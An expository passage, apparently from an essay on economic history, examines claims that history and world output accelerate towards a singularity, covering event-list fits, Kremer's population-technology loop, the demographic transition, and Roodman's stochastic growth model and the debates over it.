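The gaps between Aunger's transitions are irregular too. Before life begins, they lengthen from 200 million to 9.4 billion years. They then mostly shorten, and the last three are 50, 30 and 20 years. Aunger rejects Panov's backward extension because it assumes the same process operated in eras with different energy sources.

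### Memory and selection

Schmidhuber warns that his own list may be biased. He writes that he was born in 1963, would very much like to see history converge, and should not expect to live long past 2040. This may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and ignore those that don't.

He also suggests that the apparent acceleration may come from how people remember and record the past, not from the pace of history. People and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, such as the period from two to four lifetimes ago and the period from four to eight. If each stretch contributes one memorable event, each event will be about half as long ago as the one before it. Every generation would then see history speeding up towards its own time.

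His example is a historian in 1525. Printing arrived in Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. Continuing to halve the intervals would have put the convergence of history around 1540.

The explanation predicts that convergence dates will usually fall close to the author's lifetime. This holds for Panov's date of 2004 and for the date of 1981 that Sergey Grinchenko calculated in 2001. The American historian Henry Adams fits the prediction less well, since in 1909 he calculated dates of both 1921 and 2025 using different versions of his method.

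Recent events are also easier to split into separate milestones. Modis has a single milestone 50 years before 2000 for nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, Sputnik and several other developments. If we list the atomic bomb (1945), DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) separately, the gaps are eight and four years, and the series converges in 1961. Older milestones can combine events that are much further apart. His milestone at 430 million years ago includes both the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, which appeared more than 200 million years later. There is no rule for when to combine events or separate them.

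A list whose events lie at equal distances on a logarithmic scale always gives Korotayev's result. Each gap is a fixed share of the time left, so the rate is inversely proportional to that time and β is one. Aunger accuses the earlier authors of requiring events to follow such a scale and choosing them afterwards, a procedure he calls "scale first; find events later". *How does the Universe Determine How Long We Live?* makes the scale explicit by setting the number of stages in big history equal to the base-3 logarithm of the ratio of the age of the universe to a human lifetime. This gives about 17 stages and does not depend on which events occurred.

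The close fit is less impressive for the same reason. If someone scattered 27 dates at random along a logarithmic scale from 10 billion years to 34 years before t*, Korotayev's regression would still account for roughly 97% of the variation on average, because the dates cover such a huge range. The real lists reach 99.9% because their events are spaced more evenly along the scale than random dates would be. A real law of acceleration could produce this evenness, but so could an author who chose events to avoid gaps and clusters on a chart.

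Aunger instead uses a theory to choose his events, which is an improvement, but his list is still subject to selection bias. A transition qualifies only if it started a form of organization that lasted long enough to leave evidence today, and such evidence is easier to find for steam engines than for early stone tools.

Choosing events by a different theory can remove the acceleration. Dobrolyubov (2019), in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, objects that the usual lists combine unlike changes, such as the first primates and the arrival of electricity, though no single quantity applies to all of them. His own list covers only transformations in the structure of human society since the Neolithic. Each comes 1,893 years after the one before, so the speed-up factor is one, and the last is due in 3930. His choice of events is as open to question as Panov's,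 but his list shows how much the result depends on which events are chosen.

The method does not always find acceleration in biology either. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) reports fits of a similar law to the main evolutionary events in separate groups of animals. The events come closer together for primates, horses and some dinosaurs, but further apart for echinoderms (the group that includes starfish) and the earliest rodents. Choosing events therefore does not automatically produce acceleration, but these results also count against a single law for all of life, which Panov's rule assumes.

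### How independent the lists are

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the events and dates in both lists before he fitted them. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov, who did not know of each other's work, had produced nearly the same curve. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, Panov worked in Moscow mostly from Russian ones, and the lists that Korotayev compares share no sources. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. The lists barely correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

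This is good evidence that neither author copied the other, but much weaker evidence that both found a law. If two lists share few events but give the same curve, the curve must come mostly from something else they have in common, which could be the real pace of change or the habit of picking a few events from every scale of time. Both authors were also looking back from about 2000, and so shared any bias towards the recent past. Schmidhuber makes the same point about Kurzweil, who supports his case with lists by several historians, all of them contemporary.

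Panov's list is more closely tied to earlier theories of acceleration. For human history, he follows the divisions of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza had estimated a shrink factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov presents his factor of 2.67 as confirmation of earlier calculations, but for the human events it partly reflects the divisions he took from Diakonov and Kapitza.

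Fisher and Severini, who work in political science, raise a more general objection about historical method. A curve through all of history treats wars, inventions and biological changes as one kind of thing, whereas most historians explain each by its particular circumstances. The model is supposed to explain when important events happen, but someone has to supply those events first, so in their words it "assumes what it tries to explain". They apply this objection to both Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's exponential, and note that the two men argue about the type of curve rather than the historical evidence.

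The objection is much more serious for event lists than for models of output or population. Estimates of how many people lived in 1500 may be poor, but they are estimates of a real number that doesn't depend on the model, so better evidence can correct them. No comparable evidence could show that Modis should have used 20 milestones instead of 27.

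## Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century

Event lists date an acceleration but don't explain it. The most developed explanation is a loop between population and technology. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If the loop speeds up as population rises, the growth rate rises with the level of the capability measure, so the acceleration exponent B is above zero. The loop also suggests why growth stopped accelerating. In the twentieth century, richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people.

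### The population law of 1960

In animals that compete for limited food, growth usually slows as numbers rise. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the opposite for humans. They reasoned that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so the growth rate should rise with the population, N:

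growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

The exponent 1/k is B, and a₀ is a constant. Solving the equation gives population as a function of the time left until the singularity date, t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Fitting the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958 gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. B is therefore 1.01, so the growth rate rises about tenfold with each tenfold step.

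According to the paper, population grows by any factor p in 1 − p^(−1/k) of the time left. For a doubling, that is half of the time left, though the paper gives 0.445, which doesn't follow from its formula. On this curve, population passes 400 million in 1551, 4 billion in 1980, 40 billion in 2022 and 400 billion in 2026.

The coalition argument is a hypothesis about why growth might speed up, and it doesn't cover farms, incomes or inventions. Later writers often assume that it includes inventions. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, credits von Foerster with the idea that each person has some chance of making a discovery, but that idea comes from economists.

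### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turns the loop into a model with four steps.

1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, p, working a fixed amount of land: Y = A·p^α. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so α is below one. Income per person is A·p^(α−1).
2. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles at the size that keeps income at subsistence, which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
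3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Combining the second and third steps gives the growth rate of population: g·p/(1−α).

The third step depends on what economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A better plow design takes the same work to invent whether ten villages use it or ten thousand. More people therefore produce more inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

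Population growth is proportional to population in this model, so B is one. Income per person stays constant, so output has the same exponent as population.

To test the model, Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size over 37 periods from 1 million BCE to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. The 1960 law implies nearly the same slope, 0.55 points per billion.

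The line fits early history much less well than the 92% suggests. For 5000 BCE, when there were 5 million people, the line predicts growth of 0.003% a year, while the population table shows 0.034%, about 13 times as much. For 600 CE, when there were 200 million, the line predicts 0.10% and the table shows 0.05%. These errors are tiny in percentage points, so they hardly affect the regression, but they are large relative to growth at the time. This probably explains much of the disagreement over the exponent. Kremer's estimates of B run from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and the end date, while Roodman's fit to a similar population series gives about 0.55.

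A rival explanation is that technology speeds up its own growth, regardless of population size. To match the population record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Kremer estimates that technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, while its growth rate rose far less than eightfold.

### Regions cut off by the sea

World totals provide only one history to study, but the end of the last ice age created several separate histories to compare. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

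The next table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, shortly after Columbus renewed contact. The last column shows the densities his simple model produces when he sets its one free constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People | People per km² | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
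| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 | not given |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. They had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions that still had people would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

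The model matches the order better than it matches the numbers. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It fits the Old World only if growth rises with population about six times as steeply as in the world regression, and the Old World's population would then reach infinity in about 1573.

The four regions differ in land area as well as in their number of inventors. A larger landmass is likely to have more plants and animals suitable for farming, which would rank the regions in much the same order. The comparison is good evidence that small, isolated populations advance slowly, but weak evidence that growth is strictly proportional to population.

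### When ideas get harder to find

The third step of the loop has an awkward consequence for recent history. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, it should have risen steeply after the Second World War, and it did not. The economist Charles Jones therefore proposed a more general rule, which Kremer builds into his model:

yearly gain in A = g · p · A^φ

If φ is one, this is the original rule. If φ is zero, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so the same research produces half the percentage gain once technology has doubled. If φ is below zero, ideas get harder to find even faster.

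Under this rule, B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ). The next table sets α at two thirds and converts the result into tenfold steps.

| φ | Research needed for the same percentage gain after technology doubles | B | Speed-up factor per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.83 | 6.8 |
| 0 | Twice as much | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| −0.35 | 2.5 times as much | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| −2 | 8 times as much | 0 | 1 |

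Kremer treats φ = 0 as an extreme case, but it gives a speed-up of 4.6, which equals the average across the completed eras in Roodman's output series. The lower exponents Roodman finds are therefore compatible with the loop if ideas have become considerably harder to find.

Growth can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, because people have more children when they have more food, so population rises strongly with technology. When technology doubles, population rises eightfold, which more than makes up for research that needs twice the effort. The acceleration depended on this response. If population instead grows at a steady rate n and φ is below one, technology settles at a steady growth rate of n/(1−φ), so the speed-up factor is one. If population stops growing, technological progress slows down.

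*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) develops a growth model that reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise. The loop alone cannot reproduce this pattern because it fixes income at subsistence.

### Combinations and unlocked projects

The population loop produces smooth acceleration. Other mechanisms can make growth look almost flat for a very long time and then speed up sharply without any outside cause.

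Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, measure technology by the number of different types of goods, M. People tinker with what they have. In each period every good has a small fixed chance of leading to a better version, and every pair, triple or set of four has a smaller fixed chance of combining into something new, as gliders and engines combined into airplanes. The equation is:

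new goods = P · (α₁·M + α₂·pairs + α₃·triples + α₄·fours)

Here P sets the overall chance of success, and the α terms, which get smaller from left to right, are the relative chances for each kind of combination. The long wait and the takeoff both happen because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while a hundred make 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million sets of four. With the published values, the growth rate of M rises about fivefold as M goes from 1 to 10, about 550-fold from 10 to 100 and nearly a thousandfold from 100 to 1,000.

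The growth rate still rises continuously with M, so this is not strictly a jump, but it shows that a very large speed-up in a single tenfold step needs no special cause. Koppl and colleagues conclude the same about the Industrial Revolution, which other scholars have attributed to Calvinism, England's institutions and much else. In their model, rulers who seize inventors' gains lower P, which delays the takeoff but cannot prevent it.

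The model explains less than this suggests. It takes population from historical data instead of deriving it, so it leaves out half of the loop. As the paper acknowledges, it also doesn't explain why births later fell. It has no mechanism for growth to level off after a takeoff, so it fits the start of an industrial mode of growth much better than the decades since 1960.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo built a simulation in which research projects unlock other projects. Each project is a random list of tasks. Finishing a project lets a simulated civilization do some old tasks faster and some new types of task for the first time. The number of completed projects usually grew at a rate between exponential and much faster than exponential. In some runs it followed a clear exponential trend and then turned sharply upward. Growth sometimes stalled very early, but Kokotajlo never saw a long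 exponential trend end in stagnation.

Kokotajlo was surprised that takeoffs still happened when research effort stayed fixed. Acceleration in this kind of model therefore needs only discoveries that make later discoveries easier, not a growing population. But the simulation has no link to calendar time, and Kokotajlo had looked at a handful of runs without testing the settings systematically. It shows that an exponential stretch followed by a sudden rise is possible, but not how likely one is in the real economy.

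### How the loop broke

In his fuller model, Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately to better technology. Income can stay at subsistence only if population grows about three times as fast as technology. As population rises, technology grows faster, so families must have more children to keep income at subsistence. Families can have only so many children, so population growth eventually falls short and income per person begins to rise.

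Higher income then weakens the loop further. Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the better off, which matches surveys of the evidence. His reasons for the fall include that parents' time, especially mothers', becomes more valuable as wages rise, and that education increases. Demographers call the resulting fall in births, which usually follows a fall in deaths, the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, which corresponds to a population of 4 billion on Kremer's regression line. The world passed 4 billion in 1974, when the growth rate was already falling.

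Alexander, who credits most of his ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies this to the Industrial Revolution. In this account, total output stayed on its old accelerating path, but growth began to raise incomes instead of population. Machines did much of the work that a larger population would have done, but "tractors can't invent things." More output therefore no longer automatically produced more inventors in rich societies, and growth stopped accelerating around 1960.

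The choice of 1960 is too simple. The next table compares the 1960 law with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Population on the 1960 law (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, 1960 law | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
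| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

Population grew faster than the law required in the 1960s, then fell behind the required rate during the 1970s. Because of its earlier lead, total population stayed above the curve for another two decades. Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that it was still ahead in 1994, and Shendruk (2026) says in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula worked until the 1990s. A forecaster who checked only the population total would have noticed the break about twenty years late.

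The world had about 8.2 billion people by 2025, while the law gives 40 billion for 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the population had grown less than a third of the way from 4 billion to 40 billion. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his coauthors never expected the population to keep following the law. Their paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would keep births equal to deaths with slightly more than two children per family. The world average has since fallen close to that level, mostly through families' own choices.

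### Output after 1973

Growth in world output also slowed, but by less. Roodman's series ends in 2019. Growth has averaged about 3% a year since then, which puts output in 2025 at roughly $88 trillion in 1990 dollars. The fifth tenfold step, from $16 trillion to $160 trillion, began in 1973, so after 52 years the world economy is about three quarters of the way through it on a logarithmic scale.

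The next table shows when a constant speed-up factor would have completed each step.

| Schedule | Speed-up factor | Output reaches $16 trillion | Output reaches $160 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from the third era (795 years, ending in 1887) | 3.3 | 2128 | 2201 |
| Counting from the fourth era (86 years, ending in 1973) | 3.5 | | 1998 |
| Counting from the fourth era | 4.6 | | 1992 |
| Actual | | 1973 | about 2045, if growth stays at 3% |

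Output is decades behind a projection from the fourth era. The fifth era is on course to last about 72 years instead of 19 to 25. But world output reached $16 trillion 155 years earlier than a projection from the first three eras. The slowdown since 1973 followed an unusually fast century, so one can also see it as a return towards the older trend. The data can't show which projection is the right one to use, because that depends on which era counts as normal.

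Alexander's chart has a similar weakness. It plots the economy's doubling time against years before 2020, on logarithmic scales, and the doubling times fall in a nearly straight line until about 1960. When one reader redrew it counting back from 2050 or 2100, the recent points moved close enough together that a straight line passed through nearly all of them. The bend around 1960 therefore depends partly on the reference date, although the fall in the growth rate does not.

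Fewer births directly explain only part of that fall. In World Bank figures, world output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% a year in the 2010s. Population growth fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, which accounts for a little over a third of the slowdown. The rest came from slower growth in output per person, which fell from more than 3% to about 1.8%.

In the simple version of the loop, technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so it should have more than doubled as population rose from 3 billion to 7 billion. Kremer expected technology to keep speeding up for a time after births began to fall, and income per person to grow faster as a result. Jones's rule fits the record better. With φ below one, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to population growth, and both population growth and growth in output per person fell by about two fifths. The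 match may be partly luck, since economies take decades to approach that long-run rate and the number of researchers has grown faster than the population. Still, the loop can explain the slowdown only if births fall and new ideas get harder to find.

### Has growth already peaked?

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the slowdown is evidence that the long-run acceleration of growth has ended. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, yet it now grows considerably more slowly than it did then. Vinding, who takes his figures for years before 1960 from DeLong, says three doublings had always brought clearly faster growth before. For example, output doubled about three times between 600 BCE and 1715, and growth was much faster at the end of that period than at the start.

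Vinding also points out that growth has to peak at some point. Even today's rate could continue for at most a few thousand years before reaching physical limits, and many important technologies, such as electric motors and power transmission, already work at close to perfect efficiency. It would not be surprising if growth began to decline gradually long before it reached those limits. Vinding calls the historical pattern weak evidence on its own and says it should be combined with these other reasons.

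The recent facts are sound, although how steadily growth has declined depends on how countries' output is added up. The World Bank series uses market exchange rates, which give less weight to China and India. Roodman's series adjusts for differences in living costs and shows growth averaging about 3.1% a year from 1973 to 2000 and 3.6% from 2000 to 2019. On that measure, growth dropped once, in the 1970s, and has been around 3% to 4% since.

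The claim that such a slowdown has no precedent is less secure. Around 2000 BCE, world population in Kremer's table was 27 million and growing by about 0.06% a year. Three doublings later, between 200 and 800 CE, it was around 200 million and growing by only 0.024% a year. Output then moved almost entirely with population, so output growth must have slowed too. Vinding sets aside short recessions, but this slowdown lasted six centuries. It covered only about a fifth of a doubling, though, while the modern slowdown has continued through two or three. Growth later recovered and reached new highs, so a lower growth rate after three doublings is not a reliable sign that the peak has passed.

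Christiano, whose list of doublings since the year 0 showed acceleration stopping after 1975, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same data. He grants that growth had slowed for forty years when he wrote, but he sees long stretches of slower acceleration as common in history. He considers it more speculative to extend the trend of those forty years indefinitely than to expect the older pattern to return, and he illustrates a possible return with a series of doublings.

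| Doubling ends | Length (years) | Average growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 2035 | 10 | 7% |
| 2040 | 5 | 14% |
| 2042 | 2 | 35% |
| 2043 | 1 | 69% |
| Mid-2043 | 0.5 | 139% |

The first entry in the schedule came true, since output in Roodman's series, extended to 2025, roughly doubled from 2005. This is weak evidence for the schedule, because a 20-year doubling only continues the existing pace. The second entry requires growth to average about 7% a year from 2025 to 2035. (Growth rates here are continuously compounded.) Growth in 2025 was about 3%, and official forecasts for 2026 were close to that, so growth would already have to speed up abruptly to meet the schedule.

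Christiano did not commit to these dates. He had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, and expected the economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. Current growth is therefore evidence against a 2025 start, but almost none against the later ones. The series also accelerates faster than the history it is based on. Its doubling times roughly halve at each step, which makes B about one, while the doublings on his historical list give about 0.7.

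His argument is weakest on the mechanism. Growing numbers of people drove the old acceleration, but that cause no longer operates, so the length of the old trend is a poor reason to expect it to return by itself. Another cause would have to replace population growth, as AI might if machines could do research. Vinding's argument also has a gap, because the loss of one cause of acceleration doesn't rule out another.

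### Why a constant growth rate fits better

If the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, the eightfold expansion since the 1960s should have made growth faster. With B at 0.55, the rate should have risen about 3.1-fold, from 5% to almost 16%. The actual rate today is about 3%, roughly a fifth of that.

If history instead consists of long periods of constant growth, as in Hanson's modes, growth should have stayed near 5%, which is also too high, but by a factor of less than two. Growth can stay below a mode's average for a long time without the mode having ended, as it did during the farming period between 200 and 800. This defends Erdil's version of the industrial mode, in which normal growth is near 3%, but not Hanson's preferred fit, in which growth is still rising.

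A constant rate passes this test partly because it predicts so little. It doesn't explain why growth should be 3% rather than 2% or 5%. Three doublings at a roughly steady rate fit both a mode with several doublings left and a permanent end to acceleration. Smooth acceleration could also be right before 1960 and wrong afterwards, as the population loop implies once higher incomes stop leading to larger families.

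## Testing sudden steps against smooth acceleration

Growth since the 1960s has been closer to a constant rate than to smooth acceleration. This is evidence against smooth acceleration only if chance cannot explain the gap, which the comparison did not account for. Most of the work on that problem comes from two online debates, one in 2020 between the researcher Ben Garfinkel and both Christiano and Roodman, and one in 2022 between Christiano and Erdil.

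### What a fair test needs

Any curve fits any history if nothing limits the errors. Write output as a curve plus an error:

output = f(date) + error

The curve could be an exponential, an S-curve or even, in Roodman's example, the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. The model becomes testable once it includes an assumption about how the errors behave, usually that each one is random, averages zero and is unrelated to the one before. A wrong curve breaks this assumption by producing long runs of errors in the same direction. For example, if an S-curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, every later error is positive.

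A researcher also has to check the model against data left out of the fit, because a flexible curve can match chance features of one record. Hanson did this when he refitted his models to data ending in 1900.

Finally, the rival models need similar numbers of adjustable parameters. Hanson's preferred fit has eight, and a stated error term would add at least one more, whereas Roodman's model has four. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for penalizing extra parameters, a model with five more parameters scores better on 35 data points only if it makes the data at least about 7,000 times as likely. No published comparison of steps with smooth growth appears to meet all of these conditions.

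### Roodman's random model of world output

Roodman came closest, with a model that builds chance into the growth process itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars. The part multiplied by dt, a small step of time, is the earlier smooth equation plus δ, a constant rate of loss or gain that could stand for forgotten knowledge. The dW at the end is a random shock, drawn afresh at every instant, and σ sets its size. The fit estimates s, B, δ and σ.

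Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve and treated each data point's distance from it as an error. In Roodman's equation, a shock changes the level of output, which changes all later growth. If a plague halves the economy, growth is also slower for the next few centuries. The method also works with unevenly spaced data. The first two data points are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart.

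In Roodman's model, growth and the variance of the shocks rise with output in the same proportion, so every tenfold step contains the same amount of randomness. With the fitted values, the shocks during one step typically multiply or divide output by about 1.8, not counting their effect on later growth. Roodman linked growth and variance in this way to make the equation solvable, and he warns that this may misstate how random history was.

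Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE, with one reading per decade after 1950, and gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. To check the method, he simulated thousands of histories from the fitted model and re-estimated B from each. The estimates centered on the true value and typically missed by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's. A standard test also overwhelmingly rejected constant exponential growth, but that was the only alternative he tested formally, and nobody in this debate believes in it. The test shows that growth sped up between 10,000 BCE and today, but not whether it did so in steps.

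Starting from the 2019 level of output, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite gross world product, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Both estimates depend on the equation being right, and the date changes when the data change.

| Data used in the fit | B | Speed-up per tenfold step | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
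| From 10,000 BCE, one reading per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2.7 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one reading per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers the readings a decade apart because output tends to return to its trend after a boom or a slump. Yearly data would mix that short-term pattern into the estimate of the long-term one and pull B down.

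When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point, actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is limited support for the model, because he had fitted it to the same record. The results for different centuries are also not independent, since a history near the middle of the range in one century will usually be near it in the next. The range itself is enormous. Of twenty simulated histories he plotted, one took off before 3000 BCE, and others had not by 5000 CE.

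The fit to all the data since 1 million BCE has the opposite problem, because from that starting point the model gives a 98% chance that output never takes off. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only lucky histories would contain anyone to study them. Roodman also offers a plainer explanation, that the model leaves out something important, such as the way population and income kept each other in balance.

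### Misses in both directions

A better test uses only the data available before each date. Roodman fitted the model to the record up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier faster growth. Output at all four dates since 1990 was around the 25th percentile.

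If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no relation between neighbors. Such a list would contain three readings in a row above the 90th percentile only about once in 90 tries. A formal check on the full fit gives a similar result. The percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass, perhaps only because there are so few of them, but neighboring ones are more alike than the model predicts (p = 0.007).

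The next table shows where the fitted curve is inaccurate. For each period, it compares the growth rate that the preferred parameters predict from output at the start with the average rate that followed.

| Period | Fitted growth at the start (per year) | Actual average growth (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.014% | 0.005% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.15% | 0.04% |
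| 1000–1500 | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.37% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.52% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.66% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 5.6% | 3.5% |

Between 1950 and 2019 the fitted rate more than tripled while the actual rate fell. The two crossed around 1980, so the fitted rate is about right on average over the period. A smooth curve drawn through a sudden step would miss in this way, too low just after the step and too high later. A smooth process would also produce this pattern if good or bad luck lasted for a century at a time, but Roodman's equation does not allow that.

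The recent misses are worse than the 25th percentile suggests, because the model's fitted shocks are unrealistically large. At the 2019 level of output, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points of growth a year, but in the yearly figures that Roodman lists, world growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. With shocks of a realistic size, the slow growth since 1990 would lie far outside the model's range.

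The predicted explosion date has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman ended the data in 2000, B was 0.60 and the median date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the median date 16 years later. With DeLong's series, also ending in 2000, the median date was 2022. Since 2019, output has fallen below the model's median path, which reaches about $113 trillion in 2025 when started from 2019 output. Actual output in 2025 was about $88 trillion, just below the model's 20th percentile.

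### Garfinkel's review of the early data

Garfinkel's 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, compares a different pair of hypotheses. The first, taken from Kremer, is that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. The second is that growth had no such trend before modern times and then went through a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

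His main finding is that the early figures are too poor to support steady acceleration. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even recent figures can be unreliable. In the 1970s, published estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel also estimated B from the population figures up to 1700, taking them at face value, and got a range of −0.2 to 0.5. A tenfold rise in population could therefore have multiplied the growth rate by anything from 0.6 to 3.2. When he gave more weight to figures that cover longer periods, B was usually above zero, but mostly because of a single figure, the one for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. If the data are reliable, these results rule out Kremer's exponent of one for the period before 1700. They don't rule out an exponent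 just under Roodman's, and they aren't evidence for constant growth, since zero is only one of the values in the range.

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains from a region, century by century, and use the counts to roughly estimate its population. The curves often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which the archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspected that they had used the burst itself to date the start of intensive farming, since some kind of farming was usually older. He also pointed out that one can fit almost any bumpy series by joining two exponentials. Garfinkel thought there was a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help distinguish the two hypotheses at all.

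Garfinkel's case for a step therefore rests mainly on how differently the economy worked before and after it. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draft animals. They got their energy from muscle, wind and plants, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and organized research played almost no part. Garfinkel adds that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons mostly unrelated to their size. He also notes that growth can surge when a country removes an obstacle such as bad government. Premodern societies may have had many of these obstacles.

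He gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain as an example. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Manufacturing and trade also spread literacy, and organized research followed in the nineteenth century.

Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a step less likely. If seven features of the economy all matter for growth, a step requires some explanation of why they changed together. If they changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians generally do think they changed within the same few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others. This is reasonable, but a gradual acceleration would also take a few centuries. Garfinkel ultimately claimed only that a step was about as plausible as noisy acceleration. He favored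 a messier alternative to Hanson's constant modes, suspecting that growth in each era followed no simple pattern but had a rough ceiling, which rose from one era to the next.

### The replies to Garfinkel

The first of Roodman's two objections was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Growth accelerates, and the fitted curve reaches infinity, whenever B is above zero, so finding that B is not one does not answer the question in the essay's title. Garfinkel called this criticism completely valid. He had started by testing whether B is one, then revised parts of the essay to test whether B is above zero. He never switched completely, partly because zero and one are far enough apart that even crude radiocarbon curves can help distinguish them.

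The second objection was that Garfinkel compared his hypotheses by eye and never stated how much random variation either allowed, so no data could have contradicted them. Roodman conceded that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to be worth much more than verbal argument. He also accepted that the accelerations may have come in episodes, since his own model had failed to account for 1820, but he had not seen a simple set of equations that would produce such episodes.

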